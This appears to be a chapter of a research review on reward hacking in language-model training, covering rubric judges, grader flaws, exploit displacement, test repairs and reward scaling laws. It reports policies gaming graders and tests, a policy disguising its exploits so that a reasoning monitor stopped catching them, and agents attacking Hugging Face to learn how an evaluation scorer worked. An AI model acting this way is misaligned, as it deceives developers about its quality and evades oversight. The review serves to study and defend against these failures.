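METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research also investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

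Attempts to exploit a grader don't always succeed. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) audited 20 very long coding tasks and found attempts on 15 of them, but none of the attempts earned any reward. In OWE-Bench, tampering with the grader never raised a score because Cole and colleagues ran the final evaluation on a separate system with its own copy of the checking code. That protection doesn't help against code that fits only the visible cases, which accounts for far more of the gap in their results.

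## Language-model graders and incomplete rubrics

Running the final checks on a separate system protects a grader only when there is code to run. No program can decide whether an answer to a patient's question is accurate, complete and clear. For such tasks, developers can use a language model as the judge and give it a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that the judge checks one by one.

### How rubric-based training works

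Suppose a patient asks why anaemia is common in pregnancy. The rubric might contain three criteria:

- The answer states that blood plasma increases more than red blood cells do (5 points).
- It lists at least three symptoms of anaemia (3 points).
- It advises the patient to see a doctor (2 points).

The judge decides yes or no for each criterion, and the reward is

reward = points for the credited criteria / total points.

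An answer that explains the plasma and recommends a doctor but lists only two symptoms earns 7/10, or 0.7. Some rubrics also list faults, and the policy earns points by avoiding them.

As with reward models, training then favours answers that score above the average of their group, which is often 16 answers to the same prompt. An answer's weight in the update is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the answer above, with its reward of 0.7, gets a weight of +1.

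Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, found that this kind of training can produce real gains. Their best version showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating. It beat training with a judge that had no rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, graded both the training and this test, so some of the gain could come from exploiting its errors. But the policy also did up to 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, where pleasing a judge doesn't help.

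### Judge error and rubric omission

A policy can earn a high rubric score with a poor answer in two ways. In *judge error*, the judge misapplies a criterion, for example by crediting three symptoms when the answer lists two. In *rubric omission*, the rubric has no criterion for something important. For example, a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would give full marks to an answer that met all three criteria above but also falsely claimed that iron tablets are unsafe in pregnancy.

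A more accurate judge makes fewer errors in applying a rubric, but it doesn't supply criteria the rubric omits. If better grading only moves the failure elsewhere, a policy trained with a more accurate judge should exploit those omissions instead of the judge's errors.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, with machine-written rubrics. In each domain they trained it once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), keeping all other settings the same.

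A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers, but its verdicts were not used in training. To find judge errors, Mahmoud and colleagues gave the panel the same rubrics as the training judge. To find omissions, they had the panel compare the trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric.

### Judge error under training

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. Their *exploitation rate* is the percentage of these new credits, weighted by points, that all three panel models rejected.

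| Domain | Training judge | Judge's agreement with the panel on the untrained model's answers | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92% | Stayed at 15% to 21% |
| Science | Strong | 92% | Stayed at 19% to 28% |

With the weak judge, the panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The training judge's score rose much further and kept rising, so it overstated the policy's improvement. In repeat runs, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave better answers, but the exploitation rate still climbed by about 25 points.

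As with code that passes its tests, the share of credits that are wrong can also rise because real successes become rarer. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 10% of unmet criteria throughout training. If the policy newly meets 15% of the outstanding criteria between two checks, 36% of the new credits are wrong. If it later meets only 5%, 66% are wrong.

However, slower progress can't explain a fall in quality. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4 points out of 100 to a peak of 29.3 at step 200, then dropped to 27.7, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge peaked higher, at 31.9, and ended at 31.6, keeping nearly all of its gain.

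*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same reversal in separate runs, which tested a method that hides random rubric criteria during training. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold reward. On a hard subset of HealthBench, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. They point out that a constant bias in either judge would shift its scores up or down but couldn't make the two judges' scores move in opposite directions.

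Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of cause and effect in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added a known error to a judge, a bonus of 0.5 for any answer with a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise, which let them track the score with and without the bonus. They tested four such errors on two sets of tasks, and the policy learned to exploit the error in six of the eight cases.

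In these six cases, the policies did worse on tests of the trained skill than policies trained without the bonus. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after clean training, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. The policies took between 68 and 478 steps to start exploiting the errors. They were quickest when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, and slowest with self-praise, which at first appeared more in worse ones. In the two cases without exploitation, the feature may have been too rare for the policy to discover. A grader error therefore causes harm only if the policy produces the rewarded behaviour by chance often enough for training to reinforce it.

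A rubric doesn't make a weak judge safe either. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, gave rubrics to a judge that scored answers without reasoning first. The rubrics increased its agreement with their gold judge, but the policies trained with it still ended in a reversal. Without rubrics, larger judges of this type delayed the reversal and raised the peak, much as larger reward models did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

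### The same mistakes, but fewer

If a stronger judge only replaced one set of grading errors with another, a policy trained against it would exploit different errors. Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to classify all 53,447 cases in their four runs where the training judge gave a new credit that the whole panel rejected. In 36% of these cases, the judge credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim.

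The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes as the weak one, and the different types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Those proportions also barely changed during training. Within this category of error, then, a better judge made fewer mistakes without replacing them with another kind.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting a panel. At each check, they show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and calculate how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is hidden. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. But the method compares the policy with answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it is unlikely to reveal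 what the rubric omits.

### What the rubrics left out

In the medical run with the strong judge, the three-model panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it graded by the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench's prompts.

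| Quality | Training-set prompts, untrained → trained | HealthBench prompts, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

The rubrics' content may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a type of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria against errors and other faults carried only 8.6%. A rubric's author can list the facts that a good answer should include, but there are too many ways to be wrong, rambling or misleading to list them all.

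During training, the share of content-rewarding criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success rate on criteria that penalize faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 26% to 60%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. These results fit the theory that effort shifts away from ungraded qualities, but Mahmoud and colleagues caution that they have shown only a correlation. Establishing the cause would require retraining the policy with more weight on faults. Researchers can add missing criteria during training, as in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025).

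### Whether the failure moved

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to displacement, since the developer repairs the judge and the policy still ends up worse by another measure. But displacement also implies that the policy turns to a new flaw after the repair, and the policies trained with the weak judge had already exploited the rubric's omissions, more heavily than those trained with the strong one. By GPT-5.4's ratings without a rubric, overall quality in the medical runs fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in the science runs by 1.65 and 0.31. The strong judge also limited padding, with medical answers growing to 2.8 times their original length, compared with 4.1 times under the weak judge.

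Repairing the judge therefore reduced both problems, which contradicts the claim that as much failure remains after a repair as before. The weaker claim, that some failure remains, still holds. By this measure that failure was serious, because all four policies ended up worse overall than the model they started from. A developer who looked only at rubric scores would have released them as improvements.

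### How far to trust the panel

That conclusion depends on the panel's judgement without a rubric, but the panel did have instructions about what to value. It was told to rate five qualities, including conciseness, and to pay special attention to factual errors. The correctness rating also depended on the number of false claims. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with 10 claims has one error and should get a 5, while an answer with 30 claims has three errors and should get a 3. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers that met more content criteria contained more false claims, but the share of false claims hardly changed. Length could therefore explain much of the decline in correctness. Three errors may still be worse for a patient than one, but a patient may also want the additional correct information.

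The effect was also weaker on HealthBench's prompts. The panel preferred the untrained model's answers when judging without the rubric on 57% of the prompts where a majority chose a winner both with and without it. HealthBench's own rubrics give more weight to faults, at 22.5%, but they still mostly reward content. The policy's HealthBench score rose even as the panel's overall rating of its answers to those prompts fell. HealthBench can therefore reveal a judge error that its own grader doesn't share, but it is much less useful for finding omissions, because its rubrics tend to leave out the same things.

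The panel is also less of an improvement on the strong judge than the study's design implies. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical and science experts, using a measure that weights passes and fails equally, with 100 as perfect agreement. The panel's members scored between 79 and 81, the strong judge scored 80, and the weak judge 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected in the strong judge's runs may therefore include many cases where the panel was wrong. The gap between the weak and strong judges is better supported because it also appears in the comparison with experts.

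The experts had graded answers by GPT-4 models, which nobody had optimized against these judges. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) similarly checks its judge against 60,896 physician labels from HealthBench's existing evaluation set. Such checks can miss errors that appear only after a policy has learned to exploit a judge, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with reward models.

In an extreme example from Liu and colleagues, some policies trained with reasoning judges earned high scores from the gold judge without giving users what they had asked for, and one of these policies also scored highly on a public benchmark. The gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was also Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge, and the benchmark's grader, GPT-4.1, also graded their HealthBench runs. The training judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, which may explain why they shared its weakness. Liu and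 colleagues discovered the problem by reading the answers. A reference made of language models can therefore miss a reversal entirely, although nothing suggests that Mahmoud and colleagues' policies exploited the same weakness.

The finding about omissions rests on a single 7-billion-parameter model, because the runs with 14 and 32 billion parameters used only the weak medical judge. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

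### What human grading would add

Physicians could settle whether the longer answers are worse by comparing answers from the trained and untrained models, without a rubric and without knowing which model wrote each one. If they preferred the trained model's answers, the apparent reversal would reflect the panel's instructions more than the quality of the answers. If they preferred the untrained model's, the argument that the rubric is incomplete would no longer depend on a language model's judgments.

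Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison for research plans in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with a frozen copy of itself as the judge, using rubrics drawn from published papers. In early runs the plans kept getting longer, so they penalized any plan over 750 words. After about 120 steps, the judge's scores began to diverge from those of a stronger model, and they chose the version from step 100.

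Machine-learning experts then compared 100 pairs of plans, with three experts judging each pair. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their verdicts and judged it more thorough and more likely to lead to good results. But they preferred it only 36.4% of the time on feasibility and 43.7% of the time on how clear it was to carry out. As in the medical runs, the training made some qualities worse, but here people judged the overall result better. The length limit and early stopping may explain part of the difference, though the tasks and rubrics also differed.

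The experts' ratings also help identify the type of failure. The judge was instructed to check that each plan used money and effort efficiently, so a missing criterion probably didn't cause the loss of feasibility. During training, the judge's marks for efficiency rose while the stronger model's marks fell, which points to judge error. Adding another efficiency criterion would help little if the judge couldn't apply the existing one.

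A panel of frontier models agreed only modestly with the experts on individual pairs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The panel could still be useful for averages over many plans, but it is a poor substitute for an expert when judging a single plan.

Human graders can also notice qualities that nobody thought to list. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways for experienced attorneys to grade legal work, suggests that they may recognize qualities, such as strategic judgement, that are hard to spell out in advance. The attorneys also took only about 40% as long to compare two documents as to grade with a rubric. Expert time is still too scarce to guide every training step. Goel and colleagues' study took 225 hours of expert time, and they could run it only once, after training.

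## Finding and repairing a grader's flaws

Experts can't check every training step, so developers also look for automatic ways to find and repair a grader's flaws before or during training. To learn whether a repair removed a failure or just moved it elsewhere, they must train a policy against the repaired grader.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies language-model judges that compare a policy's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. These judges sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as gibberish, a bare claim to be correct or a message addressed to the grader. The study covers 14 such patterns.

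Since training can reinforce only what the policy already produces, Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's *exposure* as the number of rewarded answers it can expect per training step:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers that follow the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts.

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. If 4% of them use a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time, the judge accepts about 6 of those answers per step on average. If 0.3% use a second pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time, it accepts only about 0.7 per step. An audit of the judge alone would rank the second flaw as worse, but the policy will probably exploit the first one sooner.

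Lyu and colleagues recorded the exposures before training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, against seven judges in 36 main runs. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of them. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. In five runs, that pattern was neither accepted at the highest rate nor produced most often by the policy.

Acceptance rate alone did better when the task was to separate the patterns that the policy exploited at any point from those it never exploited. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, acceptance rate scored 0.937 and exposure scored 0.974. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers scored 0.379, worse than chance. Of two related judges, the policy exploited the more accurate one in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one in one of three. This agrees with Eisenstein and colleagues'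 finding about the accuracy of reward models.

Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers followed any of the patterns, so Lyu and colleagues inserted the patterns into the examples used to fine-tune it. In the main runs, the inserted patterns made up about a quarter of these examples. Three control runs without inserted patterns showed no exploitation. In six further runs, the inserted patterns made up only 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and in all six, exposure still identified the first pattern exploited. The experiments therefore support the ranking of flaws, but provide little evidence about how often a policy would start exploiting them on its own. The ranking also covers only known flaws.

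One judge, xVerify, accepted each tested pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited it. xVerify still made mistakes, but none of the known ones occurred often enough for training to reinforce them.

### How much a repair has to achieve

In the main runs, a pattern collected between 234 and 804 rewarded answers before exploitation set in, and the delay was roughly inversely proportional to the pattern's exposure. Halving the acceptance rate should therefore about double the delay. If the same count applies to longer runs, more training could lead to the exploitation of rarer flaws. A pattern with an exposure of 0.2 would need about 2,000 steps to collect 400 rewarded answers, but these runs lasted only 300 steps.

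However, training also compares each answer with others to the same problem, so a pattern becomes more common on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's typical answer. If the judge accepts 26% of typical answers, a pattern with a 30% acceptance rate spreads very little, and one with a 5% rate becomes rarer. By this account, repairing the judge can stop a pattern from spreading even if the judge still sometimes accepts it.

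This also helps explain why the policy exploited the judges only on hard problems. An accepted answer gets a weight of about +2.5 in the update if the judge accepts only one answer out of eight, but about +0.5 if it accepts six. Early in training, the exploited judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and almost two thirds of the answers to easy ones. The same flaw is therefore more dangerous on work that the policy can rarely do properly.

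### Blocking one flaw at a time

Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the most accepted pattern, which was not the one the policy had exploited first, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. The other two runs showed displacement in the strict sense. When the rule blocked the pattern the policy had exploited, the policy exploited a different one, after a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

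Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while acceptance rate alone did so in none. In the fourth run, exposure predicted a pattern with a 30% acceptance rate, compared with an average of 26%, but the pattern ranked third by exposure took over instead.

The fine-tuning made displacement unusually easy by supplying the policy with 14 known patterns. A developer could avoid some displacement by blocking all the high-exposure flaws together. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. That figure isn't a safe limit, because in three of the six runs with fewer inserted examples, a second pattern with an initial exposure between 0.89 and 1.46 later replaced the first. The judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first, so it could still spread after the first appeared in most of the policy's answers.

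### Auditing test suites with coding agents

For code, the usual flaw is a missing test, which coding agents can look for. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave five agents problems from AtCoder, a competitive programming site. Each agent saw the problem statement and one correct solution, but not the official tests or the programs under audit. It then wrote up to 50 difficult inputs per problem.

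The official tests had accepted 20,375 human-written programs in the sample. Inputs from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, exposed 589 of them (2.9%) as wrong. Inputs from the other four agents raised the total to 906 (4.4%), so Codex alone would have missed about a third of the wrong programs found.

A new test can be wrong, so Xie and colleagues checked each finding. A separate program confirmed that the input obeyed the problem's rules, and eight accepted solutions determined the expected output. Simple programs that try every possibility settled disputes. Codex's inputs initially produced 729 reproducible findings, of which 140 were false alarms, mostly because the expected output was wrong. Across the five agents, the checks also discarded 1,094 programs that failed only on forbidden inputs. Without these checks, the improved suites would have rejected correct programs, which was the main fault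 OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

In a separate set of programs that AtCoder had rejected, the official tests caught 1,136 errors that Codex's inputs missed. A developer would therefore do better to use the agents' tests alongside the existing ones than in place of them.

Xie and colleagues didn't train a policy against the improved suites, so their audit can't show whether new errors would replace the old ones. Their checks also need several independent solutions and a single correct output for each input. The refund fix has neither, and an agent couldn't discover an unwritten rule by reading the fix's description.

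### Attacking a rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search for omissions in rubrics. A language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, such as the false claim about iron tablets in the anaemia example. If a quality judge confirms the defect, a repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

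The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

Accuracy levelled off after the first few rounds, which the study interprets as convergence, but the attacking model may simply have stopped finding new attacks. The same language model served as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a defect it doesn't recognize would survive every round. The evidence on reward hacking is indirect, because the study didn't compare the rubric score with a gold reward as training progressed. It relied on win rates corrected for length and style, which policies often exploit to raise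 their scores.

### Repairing tests while training continues

A policy may find some flaws only after it has improved, so Lu, Mao and colleagues repaired tests during training (*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 256 coding tasks with eight types of built-in loophole, such as tests the policy could edit or expected outputs it could read.

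At each step, every solution receives its usual reward, even if it looks suspicious. A detector then examines what the passing programs did when they ran, for example whether they changed protected files or stopped working in a clean copy of the task. If it finds such evidence, a larger model proposes a repair to the test environment. The repair takes effect only if it passes three gates:

1. The task description and the existing scored tests are intact, so the repair hasn't made the task easier.
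2. The solution that triggered the repair now fails.
3. A reference solution still passes, as do earlier solutions that the detector didn't flag.

The last two gates protect valid solutions from the detector's mistakes. If the detector flags a valid solution, the gates accept a repair only if it makes that solution fail while the reference solution passes. No repair can do this if the tests give all valid solutions the same result. The detector raised 448 false alarms across two of the runs, and the gates rejected every resulting repair. But when a description leaves a detail open, a new test could reject a valid solution that handles the detail differently from the reference.

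Over the whole of training, 36.9% of solutions passed by exploiting a flaw when there was no defence, compared with 0.06% when flaws were repaired. Lu and colleagues also measured Pass@8, the share of tasks that the policy solves correctly in at least one of eight attempts, on 120 held-out tasks. The starting model scored 24.2%. The score was 46.7% after training with repairs and 21.7% after undefended training, so undefended training did not improve the policy on this measure.

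### Repairs compared with penalties

A simpler defence is to withhold the reward from solutions that look like exploits. Lu and colleagues compared several defences, using the same starting model for each.

| Defence | Exploits during training | Held-out Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Penalty based on the policy's reasoning and code | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Penalty based on code alone | 0.25% | 39.2% |
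| Penalty based on execution evidence | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Removing flagged tasks from training | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Ignoring flagged solutions in the update | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repairing the tests | 0.06% | 46.7% |

The penalty based on execution evidence used the same detector as the repairs and also nearly ended exploitation, so the repairs' main advantage was in what the policy learned. The detector sometimes flagged valid but slow programs, and the penalty removed the reward from more than ten times as many valid solutions as exploits. The repair gates cancelled such mistakes. The 95% intervals for Pass@8 overlap (30.0% to 46.7% for the penalty, 37.5% to 55.0% for the repairs), but the repairs did better in a task-by-task comparison of the policies (p = 0.015).

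The penalty based on reasoning and code produced a clear case of displacement, because it added a second grader whose errors optimization also exploited. This grader was a language model that read each solution along with the policy's reasoning and withheld the reward if it recognized an exploit. The policy kept exploiting the tests but increasingly described its exploits as routine engineering. After step 67, the language model caught fewer than 1% of them.

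Repairing the tests only before training fixed 9 of the 256 tasks and barely reduced exploitation. When Lu and colleagues also copied each successful repair to similar tasks, repairs before training covered 192 tasks, cut exploitation to 0.05% and raised Pass@8 to 41.7%. With repairs during training, Pass@8 reached 44.2% without copying and 46.7% with it. Repairing before training therefore gave much of the benefit of repairing during training, as long as one repair could fix many tasks.

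### Whether new exploits replaced the old ones

Lu and colleagues tested for displacement with 64 tasks containing two types of loophole absent from all earlier training. They identified exploits with an independent correctness check that was not used in training. The policy from undefended training exploited these tasks in 26.2% of attempts, and the policy trained with repairs never did. On the 120 held-out tasks, whose loopholes nobody had repaired, the rates were 83.0% and zero. The policy trained with repairs had therefore largely stopped attempting exploits, even where they would have worked. The policy trained with the execution penalty didn't exploit either set of tasks, so this benefit isn't specific to repairs.

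This is good evidence against displacement in this setting, but the conditions were favourable. Lu and colleagues built all the loopholes, and their detector caught every exploit of the two new types. The model had also been fine-tuned on 3,000 examples of reward hacking and 8,000 honest ones, so its exploits probably resembled what it had already seen. A stronger policy might find types of exploit that the designers had not anticipated and the detector would miss.

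The refund fix has a different flaw, a missing test, which leaves no suspicious trace when the program runs. For 32 tasks with only two or three test cases each, Lu and colleagues ran the passing solutions on new inputs and looked for disagreements. They then added tests for those inputs, using a reference solution to get the expected outputs. This reduced exploitation from 22.3% to 2.1%. As with ensembles of reward models, comparing solutions can't reveal an error they all share. When solutions agree, Lu and colleagues also check them against the task description, but that wouldn't help with the shop's unwritten rule.

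Repairs can also come too late to stop a policy from exploiting other flawed tests. In another run, repairs began after the policy had already learned to exploit the tests. Exploitation on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps. After 80 steps, however, the policy still exploited the tests in 85.7% of its attempts at held-out tasks, where the tests had not been repaired.

### Hiding rubric criteria at random

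Rubrics don't usually come with a reference solution for testing a repair. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang et al.) leaves the rubric unchanged and randomly hides some of its criteria at each training step. With ten criteria and a dropout rate of 50%, a different five count towards the reward at each step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same five, so their scores remain comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns its reward only about half the time.

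For an 8-billion-parameter model, hiding half the criteria (dropout) raised the average gold score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. But the gold score still fell from its peak. On science questions, it fell by 16.4 points with dropout and 21.5 without it. The medical peak hardly changed, at 31.5% with dropout and 31.2% without it. A developer who stopped ordinary training at the medical peak would have done better than dropout's late average, so dropout is most useful to someone who can't tell when to stop.

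The benefit also varied. A 50% rate didn't help the smallest model on medical questions, and a 60% rate lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because it concentrated optimization on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

Dropout works less well when criteria are near-duplicates. If three criteria all reward clear organization, hiding each one independently half the time removes all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues also tried hiding such criteria together, which improved the gold score further at every model size.

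Their mathematical analysis suggests why dropout slows the failure without ending it. Hiding criteria at random leaves each answer's relative reward about the same when averaged over many steps. It mainly adds noise, mostly to the rewards of answers that lead because of a single criterion, and it does not remove the judge's errors or the rubric's omissions.

### Graders that change with the policy

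A fixed rubric becomes less informative as a policy improves, because most of the policy's answers come to meet the same broad criteria. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), a rubric-writing model reads several of the policy's current answers to a prompt and writes criteria on which they differ. Training alternates between this model and the policy.

The rubric writer receives a reward of v(1 − v) for each criterion, where v is the share of answers that meet it. The reward is highest, at 0.25, when half the answers meet the criterion, and zero when all or none do. But it doesn't depend on whether the answers that meet the criterion are better, so a criterion that favours short answers could receive as much reward as one that favours long ones. The rubrics must therefore also correctly rank a separate set of answers whose order of quality is already known.

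Policies trained this way won 67.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, compared with 58.5% for policies trained with fixed rubrics from a model about 30 times as large as the rubric writer. In a second round, the updated rubric writer improved the policy more than the previous version did on all four writing and conversation benchmarks. Language models judged the responses on these benchmarks, but the policies also improved on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

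Tencent also used the method for a model that answers questions in WeChat Search. In a controlled comparison, people searched more, stayed longer and showed more positive behaviour with this model than with the previous one, although Tencent withheld the figures. Search volume and time spent are themselves proxies for whether people got good answers.

Wang and colleagues hypothesize in their survey that the grader and the policy may come to share blind spots. DynamicRubric has some of the conditions for this. The policy, the rubric writer and the model that applies the rubric can all start as copies of one language model. The model that applies the rubric also never changes, so new criteria can't correct its mistakes. The reported results can't rule the problem out, because they cover two rounds of training and rely mainly on language models as judges. A stronger test would run many rounds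 and have people compare the answers after each one.

One protection is to keep part of the system out of reach of both. DynamicRubric uses ranked answers for this, and Lu and colleagues' repairs use reference solutions. In *CoHARL*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) revised the software through which a coding agent uses its tools while the agent was learning, but kept the final evaluation fixed. They warn that even this creates new ways to exploit the reward, since the revised software could show the agent hidden tests. A gate screens each revision for access to hidden tests, and in a separate check it rejected six proposals that would have allowed it.

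A fixed reference can also become outdated. Answers ranked before training may provide little information about the differences between much better answers later on. The WeChat developers can update their ranked answers to correct the grader's direction, but someone then has to supply new rankings that don't repeat the grader's errors.

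## Whether graders can keep pace with optimization

New rankings have to come from people, whose judgements cost far more than another sample from the policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how many human judgements a given amount of optimization needs. They conclude that the attainable gain in quality grows roughly in proportion to

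√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of preference comparisons behind the reward model and K is how far the policy may move from its starting point, in nats of KL divergence. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Once K exceeds ln M, harder optimization brings no further gain unless the developer also collects more comparisons.

### How much optimization the data supports

The result comes from a simplified model of selection from a huge pool of possible answers. Each answer's quality is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. People compare M pairs of answers without knowing which prompt will come up. The starting policy picks a relevant answer without regard to quality, while the optimized policy can use the comparisons.

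Two limits apply. Moving K nats away from the starting policy raises expected quality by at most σ√(2K), however much the policy knows. The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and because the qualities are independent, they reveal nothing about any other answer. At best, the policy finds the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution beats the average by at most σ√(2 ln N). Together, the limits give

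gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The table assumes that every answer is relevant to every prompt (p = 1), which makes the comparisons as useful as they can be.

| Comparisons | KL divergence they can support | Maximum gain, in standard deviations of quality |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.2 |
| 300,000 | 13.3 nats | 5.2 |
| 30 million | 17.9 nats | 6.0 |
| 243 million | 20 nats | 6.3 |

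A developer with 300,000 comparisons would need about 800 times as much data to use 20 nats of optimization, and the maximum gain would rise by only 23%. The data supports less optimization when prompts overlap less. If only one answer in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt, 300,000 comparisons support 6.4 nats.

In best-of-n sampling, K grows roughly with ln n, so the number of comparisons has to grow in proportion to the number of samples to keep pace. Samples are far cheaper to produce, so their number can easily grow faster. But falling behind makes little difference in this model. At 300,000 comparisons, doubling both the comparisons and the samples would raise the maximum gain by less than 3%.

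Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can achieve a gain of this order. For example, 300,000 comparisons are enough to compare every pair among 774 answers and rank them all. The best answer is about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and picking it takes 6.7 nats. The 13 nats in the table are therefore an upper limit, and a developer may run out of useful information well before reaching it.

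### Why the bound implies a plateau

Under this bound, the gain levels off as optimization increases, whereas Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. The results differ because of how the grader scores answers it has no information about. In Aouad and colleagues' proof, an answer's score is its expected quality given the comparisons. An answer that nobody compared gets the average score, so optimization doesn't push the policy toward it. The expected score equals the expected quality at every level of optimization, so expected quality can't fall while the expected score rises.

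A real reward model extrapolates to unfamiliar answers and may score them far too high. The law therefore describes what a given amount of data could support with an ideal grader. A developer with a real reward model may get less, and the pessimistic scoring methods tested on reward models are meant to recover some of the difference.

### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M in a larger version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold reward and labelled 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 answers and selected among them by the proxy's score. They then recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

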